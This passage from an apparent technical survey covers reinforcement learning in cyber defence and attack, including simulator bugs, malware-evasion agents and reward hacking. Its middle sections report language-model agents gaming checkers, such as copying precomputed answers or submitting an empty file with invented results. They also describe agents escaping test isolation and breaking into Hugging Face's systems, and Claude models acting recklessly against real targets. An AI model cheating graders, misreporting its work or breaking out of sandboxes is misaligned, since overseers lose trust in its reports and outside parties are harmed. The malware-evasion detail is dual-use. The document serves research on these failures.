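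The experiment also gives only limited support to claims about CybORG's accuracy. Bates and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the emulator had been used to validate that all actions, observations and state changes were consistent with the simulator. But the 2021 tests covered only an attacker on three machines and revealed several mismatches. The developers had not yet implemented the defender's actions for such tests.

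### Testing for dependence

The most direct test is to fix the bug. Emerson and colleagues have published a repaired version of CAGE 2, so researchers can train defenders in both versions and test each defender in both. Suppose the average scores over several training seeds are:

| Trained in | Tested in the original | Tested in the repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −15 | −40 |
| Repaired version | −18 | −20 |

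Repairing the bug lowers the original defenders' score from −15 to −40, but part of this drop may come from the repair making the task harder. Defenders trained in the repaired simulator score −20 there, which suggests that the harder task accounts for about 5 of the 25 points. The other 20 come from habits that worked only in the faulty simulator. If a simulator has several bugs, repairing them one at a time would show which ones matter.

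Some simulator artefacts have no obvious fix because nobody knows the correct value. The experimenter can instead vary the detection rate, the attacker's order of exploits or the turn order between episodes. A policy that relies on one particular value should then lose more reward than a policy trained across the whole range.

Replaying policies in an emulator can reveal flaws that nobody has thought to look for. This is difficult in CAGE 2. According to Hicks and colleagues, the developers of the simulator Cyberwheel tried to extend CAGE 2's version of CybORG and listed the lack of an emulator among its six main problems. *FOE-Dreamer* (2026) avoids a handwritten simulator by collecting experience in an emulated network, then learning a model of that network and training the policy on episodes the model generates. The learned model can also contain errors, so the policy still needs testing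 in the emulated network, where *FOE-Dreamer* evaluates it.

Emulated tests can also mislead. In several rounds of experiments by Nyberg and colleagues, the attack software was malfunctioning, and the researchers credited the defenders with stopping it. They discovered the mistake only when a defender that does nothing performed very well. After that, they ran the attacker without a defender at the start of each day. In another early version, blocking a machine's traffic also cut off its alerts, so the defender could no longer observe the machine it had just isolated.

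Scores alone can miss these problems, so the tests should also compare actions. A useful log records each action, the host it targeted, the alert that preceded it and whether it had any effect. The audit by Rice and colleagues showed that, in CAGE 4, the log also has to separate the actions that ran from those that the simulator discarded. For the unreliable penalty in CAGE 2, the tests should compare how often the defender rebuilds a host after exploits that trigger the penalty and after exploits that don't. If the two rates differ, but the difference disappears across several seeds when the defender trains in the repaired simulator, the bug very likely caused the difference in behaviour.

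## Exploited rewards in attack agents and language model agents

An attack agent usually gets its reward from an automatic checker, such as a malware detector or a program that looks for a secret string. The checker checks for only one sign of success, which can make reward hacking possible.

### Malware that evades detection but may not run

Researchers train agents to disguise malicious programs, both to find weaknesses in detectors and to create examples for training better detectors. These studies use static detectors, which evaluate a file without running it. At each step, the agent makes one edit from a fixed list and the detector evaluates the result. The edits are supposed to leave the program's behaviour unchanged, but a static detector can't check whether they do.

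Suppose the agent earns 10 points whenever a file gets past the detector. If evading detection and still running are independent, two hypothetical edits would earn the following:

| Edit | Files that evade detection | Files that still run | Average reward for evasion alone | Average reward if the file must also run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30% | 98% | 3.0 | 2.94 |
| Second | 60% | 8% | 6.0 | 0.48 |

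PPO would learn to prefer the second edit under the first reward, although it destroys most of the programs.

An early paper, *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues, 2018), gave an agent 10 points for evading a malware detector and nothing otherwise, with up to ten edits per file. The agent learned with ACER, a replay method that the 2017 PPO paper compared with PPO. It evaded the detector with 10% to 24% of new files, depending on the type of malware, while random edits succeeded with 9% to 23%. Only eight of ten evasive files worked properly when the researchers ran them in a virtual machine.

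Kozák, Jureček and colleagues (2023), in *Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware*, later applied each edit to 100 harmless programs and compared how the programs behaved before and after. The two most damaging edits in the 2018 toolkit left only 4 and 8 programs working. Nine of the ten edits in their own toolkit left at least 91 working, and the tenth left 66.

The agents in the 2018 study do not seem to have exploited this flaw. On three of the four malware collections, their most successful edit left 73 of the 100 programs working in the later test. The same edit was also the most successful on those collections when edits were chosen at random. The broken files show that the reward was faulty, but not that the agents learned to break them.

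Kozák and colleagues then trained PPO with their safer edits. The reward still came only from the detector, so only the choice of allowed edits guarded against broken programs. This takes much less computation than running every altered file during training, but errors can add up over several edits. If each edit preserves 98% of programs and failures are independent, ten edits preserve about 82%. The agent could make up to 50 edits, but the study tested them only one at a time.

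The table compares PPO with random edits from the same list. Both tried to evade the first detector, and the researchers then tested the resulting files on the others:

| Method | Detector used for the reward | Second machine learning detector | Eight commercial antivirus programs, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 53.84% | 11.41% | 2.31% |
| Random edits | 36.88% | 7.65% | 11.65% |

PPO clearly did better than random edits against the detector that supplied its reward, but random edits were about five times as successful as PPO against commercial products. PPO had probably learned the weaknesses of one detector. If the goal was to evade that detector, this is overfitting rather than reward hacking, but it makes the score a poor measure of how well the method evades detection in general.

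Newer PPO methods have higher reported evasion rates. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (Košťál and Jureček, 2026) cites a rate of 98.67% against a widely used research detector, as reported by the developers of MalwareTotal. Another method, MEME, gives 10 points for evasion and smaller rewards for lowering the detector's suspicion score (*REPLICANT*, 2026). The smaller rewards resemble potential-based shaping and give PPO more frequent feedback, but they also depend only on the detector.

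Košťál and Jureček used several such tools to build a public collection of almost 78,000 altered files. They did not test whether the files still worked, and acknowledge that some may not. They found that one tool, which combines reinforcement learning with another kind of generator, produced identical output for different input files. This happened 332 times in one half of the collection and 2,143 times in the other. A single file is unlikely to preserve the behaviour of several different programs, but it could count as a successful evasion each time. The researchers replaced these files. The cause may have been an ordinary software bug, since nothing indicates that the agent learned to produce the duplicates.

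Faulty examples can also mislead the people building detectors. Anderson and colleagues retrained their detector on evasive ransomware, and the agent's success rate fell from 12% to 8%. They warned that the editing software leaves traces in every file it changes. A retrained detector could learn to recognise those traces instead of malicious behaviour, and would look stronger than it was.

### When an unexpected exploit is the goal

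Researchers sometimes want an agent to find attacks they did not anticipate. A cache-timing attack, for example, infers secret data from how long a processor takes to access memory. An agent searching for one can be rewarded for guessing a secret correctly. If it repeatedly guesses new secrets correctly, it has found a real leak, however strange its method, unless it read the secrets from somewhere outside the processor model or the model leaks information that the real processor doesn't.

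Malware evasion has no such complete check, because getting past the detector is only part of the task. The two cases differ in how closely the check matches the task's purpose, so a surprising solution is not by itself a sign of reward hacking.

### Bonuses that trapped an attacker

A Stanford student project used PPO to train an attacker and a defender on a network of four machines running real services. On each side, a policy chose a machine and a tool, and Qwen3.5-9B, a small language model, wrote the commands. The attacker's goal was to capture flags, which are secret strings that only an intruder with enough access can read, and it also earned bonuses along the way.

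Three early versions of the reward had unintended effects:

| What earned points | What it encouraged |
|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities remaining in the network | Doing nothing useful, since the vulnerabilities were there from the start |
| Each valid command | Scanning the network again and again |
| Stealing login details | Stopping after the theft instead of using them |

The students reduced the bonus for valid commands and penalised repeated scans. In the final version, a valid command that ran without errors earned 0.025 points, so 140 of them would match the 3.5 points for a user-level flag. They kept this small bonus because without it the language model began to produce malformed commands. They removed the separate bonus for stealing login details, and the attacker then captured a flag that required full control of a machine.

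The trained attacker stole login details in 71% of episodes and captured a user-level flag in 21%, compared with 5% and 2% for the untrained model. Its average reward was still lower because it attempted difficult attacks that often failed. The untrained model mostly scanned the network, which was safe but achieved little.

The behaviour changed after the students changed the bonuses, which is fairly strong evidence of reward hacking. But the project was very small. Its main results come from one training run of about 16 updates, which captured a single full-control flag. The students also made several changes to the reward and the prompts along the way.

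### How GRPO differs from PPO

For a language model, the situation is the text so far and each action is a token (a word or part of a word). Many developers train these models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024. GRPO keeps PPO's probability ratio and clipping but has no critic. A critic is often about as large as the language model itself, so removing it saves a lot of memory.

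GRPO instead has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the results. If attempt i earns reward r_i, and the rewards in its group have an average of μ and a standard deviation of σ, its advantage is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so useful work, wasted steps and any cheating that led to the reward all get equal credit. With PPO, a good critic would raise its prediction when the model found the answer, so more of the credit would go to the step that found it.

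Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a security exercise, with 1 point for the correct flag and nothing otherwise:

| Attempts with the correct flag | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

If the exercise is impossible to solve honestly, the model learns nothing from it until one attempt finds the flag by cheating. That attempt then has a large positive advantage, and all the honest ones have a negative advantage. Once seven of the eight attempts cheat, the honest one is discouraged more strongly than any of the cheating ones is encouraged.

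Giving partial credit for honestly stopping doesn't necessarily solve this. If seven attempts stop and earn 0.5 points each while one cheats and earns 1, the advantages are still −0.38 for each stop and 2.65 for the cheat, because GRPO rescales rewards within the group. PPO would also favour the cheating attempt, since it earned more than the others. The checker has to detect the cheating and score it below an honest stop.

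### Checkers that language models can exploit

Capturing a flag shows that an agent obtained a secret, but not how. ExploitGym, released in May 2026, is a public set of 898 exercises in which a model must turn a known software bug into a working attack. Doyhenard (2026) reports in *Learning to Cheat* that the strongest model captured 226 flags but used the intended bug for only 157 of them. The creators added a second check to identify which bug each attack had used. The other 69 captures are failures only if the purpose is to test the given bug, and they would be useful to a company looking for any weakness in its software.

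*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured clearer forms of cheating on general computer tasks, such as analysing logs and building a prediction model. In one case, OpenAI's o3 found the scorer's file of precomputed answers and copied from it. In another, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checking program, found that it never opened the prediction model, and submitted an empty file in place of the model, along with invented results.

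The rate of such behaviour ranged from 0% to 13.9% across 13 models. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained with GRPO, had the highest rate. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and initial training but was then trained mainly to imitate examples, had a rate of 0.6%. The difference suggests that reinforcement learning encouraged the cheating, but the later training also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the algorithm's effect.

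There is stronger evidence that the models depended on flaws in the test environment. Simple repairs, such as hiding the scorer's files, cut the average cheating rate by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The repairs did not reduce the number of tasks the models solved. Some models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions, so a low rate on easy tasks may not carry over to difficult ones.

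### OpenAI's o1 test and the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's 2024 safety report on the o1 model described an early case of what it called reward hacking in a security exercise. The machine the model was supposed to attack had failed to start. The model found a misconfigured part of the test system, used it to start a new copy of the machine, and obtained the flag without carrying out the intended attack. This happened in a test, so the success did not itself train the model.

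A much more serious case followed in July 2026. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full abilities. Agents that should have been isolated found a way onto the internet and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The developer Simon Willison recounts that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing which model was responsible, and that OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that its agents were behind it. Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder.

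Hugging Face and OpenAI both give cheating as an explanation. Doyhenard quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that the intrusion was, from the agent's point of view, "an attempt to cheat the evaluation". Fortune (2026) reports that a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's analysis said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names attempts to look up solutions online as a primary driver. It also attributes the incident to the agents' persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, their unauthorised communication and their willingness to adopt one another's goals.

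Good evidence supports the role of impossible tasks. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the exercises that the agents discussed with one another. The agents were therefore about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved exercise as a solved one.

The break-in did not improve the agents' scores. Most agents already had the correct flag through an easier form of cheating. They had read online that the scorer also checked whether an attack used the intended bug, so they kept looking for a way to pass that check, which OpenAI's version of the scorer did not have. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, also reports that the agents found a general way to cheat early on and then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it. The earlier cheating was successful reward hacking,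 while the break-in was an attempt at it based on a mistaken belief about the scorer.

It is less certain how far training caused this behaviour. OpenAI's technical report describes a training task in which an agent had to recreate a hidden software library. The agent exploited a flaw in the set-up, copied the original and received a positive reward. In another task, an agent had to set the time on a social media post but had no tool for doing so. It gained full control of its test computer, changed the time and was also rewarded. OpenAI found that agents probed their surroundings this way more and more often during one of the training runs behind the main model.

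These records show that training rewarded similar shortcuts, and OpenAI says this may have contributed to the breach. The causal link is an inference, because OpenAI has not reported retraining the model with the faulty tasks repaired. In some tests, giving a model the instructions and supporting software from OpenAI's public products reduced its tendency to attack outside infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

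OpenAI says it used reinforcement learning but does not name the algorithm, so whether it was PPO is unknown. The explanation would hold for PPO, GRPO or a similar method, since all of them make rewarded behaviour more likely. OpenAI is expanding its use of checkers that assess how an agent completed a task and reward it for recognising a broken task or stopping safely.

### Recklessness in Anthropic's tests

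In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026, Anthropic examined cases in which its Claude models broke into real systems during security tests after being told that everything was simulated. It found that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

Recklessness and reward hacking can cause similar damage, but they call for different tests. Repairing the scorer would show whether an agent was trying to cheat it. An experimenter could test for recklessness by keeping the scorer the same and varying how clearly the agent can tell that a target is real. A reward that counts only completed tasks might encourage recklessness, since a careless success earns as many points as a careful one, but the finding of recklessness does not show that the training reward caused it.

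## Whether trained defenders hold up against new attackers and on real networks

PPO fits a defender's policy to the attackers that appear in training, so the defender can fail against new ones even when its reward is sound and its simulator is accurate.

### Why a new attacker changes the right response

A defender has to work out from alerts what an intruder is doing, and the right conclusion depends on the intruder's habits. Suppose that in training, when an alert on a server stops, the intruder has gone 95% of the time. Leaving an intruder in place loses 10 points, and rebuilding the server loses 1. Waiting therefore loses 0.5 points on average, so PPO learns to wait. A more patient intruder might still be there 40% of the time. Waiting would then lose 4 points on average, but the policy would still wait because the alerts look the same.

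A new attacker can also create situations that hardly ever occurred in training, so PPO had little data from which to learn a response.

The specialists trained on B-line and Meander had large losses when the attacker changed. How well a defender copes with a new attacker may also depend on the algorithm. The *ARCD Track 1 Newsletter* (2025) from Frazer-Nash, the consultancy that led this research for the UK's Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence programme, describes a CAGE 2 project in which a variant of DQN was more robust than PPO against unfamiliar attackers. It gives no scores, so the size of the difference is unknown.

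Defenders can lose less performance on a changed network if their design allows for the change. In another project, PPO defenders shared their beliefs about the attack with one another. After training on 9 nodes, they won 88.4% of episodes on a 50-node network, a result Frazer-Nash describes as indicative.

### The deception experiment

Molina-Markham, Winder and Ridley (2021), in *Network Defense is Not a Game*, argue that a defender should train on a range of networks and attackers, because the rules of network defence keep changing. Their example is a simulated 10-node network where an attacker tries to steal valuable data. The defender observes counts of events such as file transfers, logins and failed requests. It can isolate a host or move it to another network, either existing or new. The reward favours trapping the attacker in a decoy network and penalises action against innocent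 hosts.

The researchers first trained defenders with PPO and two other algorithms, at several learning rates. The best DQN-based defender learned to let the attacker steal fake data, which earned an average reward close to the maximum of 1. The PPO defender trained at a learning rate of 0.01 usually let the attacker steal the real data. That rate is about 33 times the Stable-Baselines3 default, so this result is weak evidence against PPO.

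The attacker then mixed in actions that ordinary users perform. With the same settings as before, the DQN-based defender failed to learn a suitable policy, and the attacker stole the real data most of the time. The published deception result covers only DQN, so it doesn't show how PPO would have done.

The experiment is often relevant to claims about unfamiliar attackers, but its training curves come from a defender trained against the deceptive attacker. They show that deception made the task harder to learn. A likely reason is that event counts no longer distinguished the attacker from ordinary users, in which case the problem would lie in the observations as well as the attacker model.

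### Training an attacker against a frozen defender

A fixed list of test attackers can miss a weakness that none of them happens to exploit. An approximate best response is an attacker trained to find such weaknesses in one particular defender:

1. The experimenter freezes the defender, so that it stops learning.
2. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains an attacker against it.
3. The experimenter compares the new attacker's payoff with that of the current attackers.
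4. The new attacker joins the pool, the defender trains against the enlarged pool, and the process starts again.

The gain in the third step is the defender's exploitability:

$$E(\pi_B) = U(\hat{\pi}_R, \pi_B) - U(\sigma_R, \pi_B)$$

Here π_B is the frozen defender, σ_R is the current mixture of attackers, π̂_R is the newly trained attacker, and U is the attacker's average payoff. *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (2026) explains that the response is approximate because finding the best possible attacker is intractable in large networks.

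Retraining against only the latest attacker could make the defender forget earlier ones. BAE Systems, working for the UK programme, instead kept several generations of defenders and chose among them at random. The probabilities come from a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side can gain by changing its own. In this hypothetical example, the numbers are the attacker's payoffs:

| Defender | Attacker 1 | Attacker 2 | Worst case |
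|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| B | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| A in a third of episodes, B in the rest | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The mixture has a better worst case than either defender alone.

BAE Systems first tested the winner of CAGE 2, Cardiff's defender with its PPO specialists, and found it highly exploitable. Trained attackers threatened it more than the contest's scripted attackers did. A follow-up project used the retraining loop to produce more robust defenders. In *AI vs. AI*, Miles reports that exploitability in CAGE 2 fell from 39.52 to −12.50, which he describes as "red unable to win". The attacker in this test used PPO, but the published result does not name the defender's algorithm, so it isn't evidence about how robust PPO defenders are.

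### Why a failed search does not prove safety

An exploitability of −12.50 means that the newly trained attacker did 12.50 points worse than the attackers already in the pool. True exploitability is never below zero, because a best response could at least copy those attackers, so the negative value shows that the search was imperfect. The defender may have become very hard to beat, or PPO may have failed to find an attack that exists.

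A trained attacker gives only a lower bound on a defender's exploitability. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) treats its board-game results as lower bounds too, and warns that an agent can seem hard to exploit without being strong.

Exploitability also depends on the current pool of attackers, because it measures how much more a new attacker earns than they do. Suppose the pool earns 30 points and a new attacker earns 70, so exploitability is 40. After several rounds, the pool might earn 60 and the next new attacker 50. Exploitability would have fallen to −10, even though the defender now loses twice as much to the pool. Assessing the defender therefore requires the attackers' actual payoffs as well.

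### Trident's attackers

*Trident* is a clear example of a failed search. It tested four frozen CAGE 4 teams trained with PPO, and a PPO defender on a 15-host network in the Cyberwheel simulator. One set of attackers used ordinary PPO. For another, a 7-billion-parameter language model trained with GRPO planned the attacks, and a second model turned each plan into Python code. Running that code against the defender produced the planner's reward.

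In CAGE 4, the generated code changes how the standard attacker chooses targets, moves between stages of an attack and interprets its observations, but not which actions it can take. One version prioritised hosts where the attacker already had user or root access, while the standard attacker gives every stage equal priority.

The table shows the defenders' average scores. Each CAGE 4 figure comes from three runs of 500 episodes, and each Cyberwheel figure from three runs of 188 episodes. Lower scores mean a more successful attack.

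| Defender | Standard attacker | PPO attacker | Untrained language model | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP, retrained | −202 | −311 | −499 | −2,084 |
| HMARL3 | −133 | −272 | −598 | −850 |
| HMARL4 | −941 | −315 | −1,701 | −2,242 |
| Decentralised PPO team | −171 | −262 | −436 | −1,717 |
| Cyberwheel PPO | 4,575 | −66 | 2,108 | 36 |

The PPO attacker did less damage than the standard attacker against HMARL4, one of the two versions of H-MARL tested. The trained language model did more than twice the standard attacker's damage against the same defender, so a researcher who relied only on the PPO attacker would have missed this weakness. In Cyberwheel, the PPO attacker did slightly better than the language model, so neither is reliably stronger.

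*Trident* reports an average degradation of 628% across the four CAGE 4 teams, so their losses were about seven times as large as before. The network generator, alerts and action durations stayed the same, so the attacker's behaviour caused the change. It is less clear how much of the loss a better defender could have avoided, because a stronger attacker would hurt almost any defender and the defenders were not retrained against the new attackers.

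Attackers can also do serious damage without being trained for the purpose. The untrained language model did a great deal of harm, although its scores leave out failed runs. In the audit by Rice and colleagues, the scripted impact-focused attacker did about as much damage to H-MARL Expert as *Trident*'s trained attacker did to HMARL3. Changing a script's priorities is therefore an easy first test, and a trained attacker can look for less obvious weaknesses.

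### PrimAITE, VIRA and PalisAIDE

The UK programme also took defenders beyond simple simulators in stages. The first stage used PrimAITE, a training simulator built for the programme. A basic PPO defender faced a denial-of-service attack, which tries to make a service unavailable. An expert with more than ten years of experience helped write a rule-based defender for comparison.

PPO had a higher average reward than the rules in about half of the cases, too few to show that it was better overall. However, it adapted to an accidental network misconfiguration that the rules had missed. It also quickly learned to use new defensive actions, while updating the rules would have taken too much work.

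The Virtual Incident Response Analyst (VIRA) ran on physical equipment, including a small robot, sensors, servers and laptops. During a real attack, when the intruder set up remote control or tried to guess passwords, VIRA first dismissed the alert, then blocked only the connection involved. It used a broader block against network scanning. The researchers judged these actions comparable to a human defender's. Early field trials later showed that VIRA could issue its responses on a drone.

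QinetiQ, which evaluated the agents, reports in *Rising cyber threats and workforce gaps* that the best defender from PrimAITE moved on to PalisAIDE, a cloud-hosted virtual network that represents a military communication system. The evaluators measured whether the network's users could still meet four mission objectives. They also ran the defender without an attack to see whether it caused harm by itself. The tests revealed differences in how the two environments were configured and suggested that more varied training would help.

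| Trial | Algorithm | Network | Number of trials | Not tested or not reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrimAITE | PPO | Simulated, size not given | Not given | Other attacks, real software |
| VIRA | Reinforcement learning, type not given | Physical, number of devices not given | One attack described | Success rate, false alarms from normal use |
| PalisAIDE | Not given | Virtual, size not given | Not given | Scores, human attackers |

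These trials show that a learned defender can connect to realistic systems and carry out sensible actions, but not how often it succeeds. The same is true of the transfer from PrimAITE to Imaginary Yak, another emulated network. Frazer-Nash calls this transfer a milestone but gives no scores.

### A larger test on 37 virtual machines

In their cyber range study, Nyberg and colleagues trained PPO defenders on 2 million simulated steps and ran 134 two-hour test episodes, about 30 for each type of automated defender. They found a handful of earlier studies that trained and tested defenders on realistic networks, all with fewer than ten hosts.

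As described earlier, every automated defender did worse than doing nothing against an attacker that took the fastest route. A second attacker explored the network more widely. The table gives average costs against this attacker with simulated users present:

| Defender | Damage from the attack | Cost of defensive actions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 10,875 | 0 | 10,875 |
| Handwritten rule | 2,050 | 10,107 | 12,157 |
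| PPO, exact alerts in training | 1,815 | 12,456 | 14,270 |
| PPO, noisy alerts in training | 3,032 | 5,565 | 8,597 |
| Two human defenders | 1,806 | 1,069 | 2,875 |

All the defenders greatly reduced the attack's damage, but the automated ones disrupted far more of the network than the humans did. PPO trained on noisy alerts was the only automated defender with a lower total than doing nothing. Its results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 4,745. The 30 episodes were also split among two attackers and two user conditions, so each combination had only seven or eight.

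Nyberg and colleagues also randomly removed some of three less important hosts, which did not significantly affect any defender's performance. This supports using a policy that accepts a varying number of machines, but removing a few hosts is a much smaller change than moving to an unfamiliar network.

### Attacker, observation and timing failures

Hicks and colleagues separate errors in the simulated network, its users and its attackers from errors in how the designer defines the defender's observations, actions, rewards and time steps. This distinction helps locate a failure, because improving the attacker script will not fix a misleading alert in the defender's observations.

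On the cyber range, the attacker had the largest effect on every defender's results. In training, defensive actions could shut the simulated attacker out completely, but on the range the researchers had accidentally left the attacker's first machine without monitoring software, so the defender could neither observe nor disconnect that machine.

False alerts triggered by ordinary users, an observation failure, caused most of the extra defensive costs when users were present. A configuration mistake also meant that the defenders never received alerts for attempts to connect to other parts of the network, although they had learned in the simulator to expect those alerts.

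Moving a policy between simulators also tests the observations. *Crossing the Cyber Divide* (Saika, Du and Piplai, 2026) trained PPO attackers in Cyberwheel and ran them in other simulators without retraining. A shared set of attack stages linked the simulators' observations and actions, and some versions added an encoder, a neural network trained to make the two simulators' observations look alike.

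| Attacker | Wins in Cyberwheel | Wins in NetSecGame | Wins in CyberBattleSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | – | 0.2% | 0% |
| PPO, observations not matched | 21.7% | 13.5% | – |
| PPO, matched by attack stage | 99.1% | 47.4% | 0% |
| PPO, matched by stage and encoder | 60.5% | 45.2% | 100% |

In CyberBattleSim, the policy without the encoder did nothing useful because the same input position meant different things in the two simulators. Adding the encoder raised its success rate from 0% to 100%, which is good evidence that the observations caused the failure, although the test had only 20 episodes. In NetSecGame, the encoder narrowed the gap between the simulators only by making the attacker worse in Cyberwheel. The study covers attackers rather than defenders and leaves full results on emulated networks to future work.

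Timing errors arise because a real network keeps running between the policy's decisions. On the cyber range, the defender could act at most once every 30 seconds, so responding to a false alert gave the attacker extra time. Nyberg and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason why, when users were present, the fastest-route attacker's damage against the defender trained on exact alerts rose from 816 to 1,435. Some commands also failed because a queue was full, but the software recorded them as successful, so the defender acted on a wrong record of what it had done.

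The length of a step also changes how much time the discount factor's horizon covers. With γ at 0.99, the horizon is about 100 steps, which is 50 minutes if each step takes 30 seconds and more than eight hours if each takes five minutes. Nyberg and colleagues did not vary the interval between decisions, so their experiment can't show how much of the damage came from timing. Running the same trained defenders at several intervals, with the attacker and alert rules unchanged, would measure this directly.
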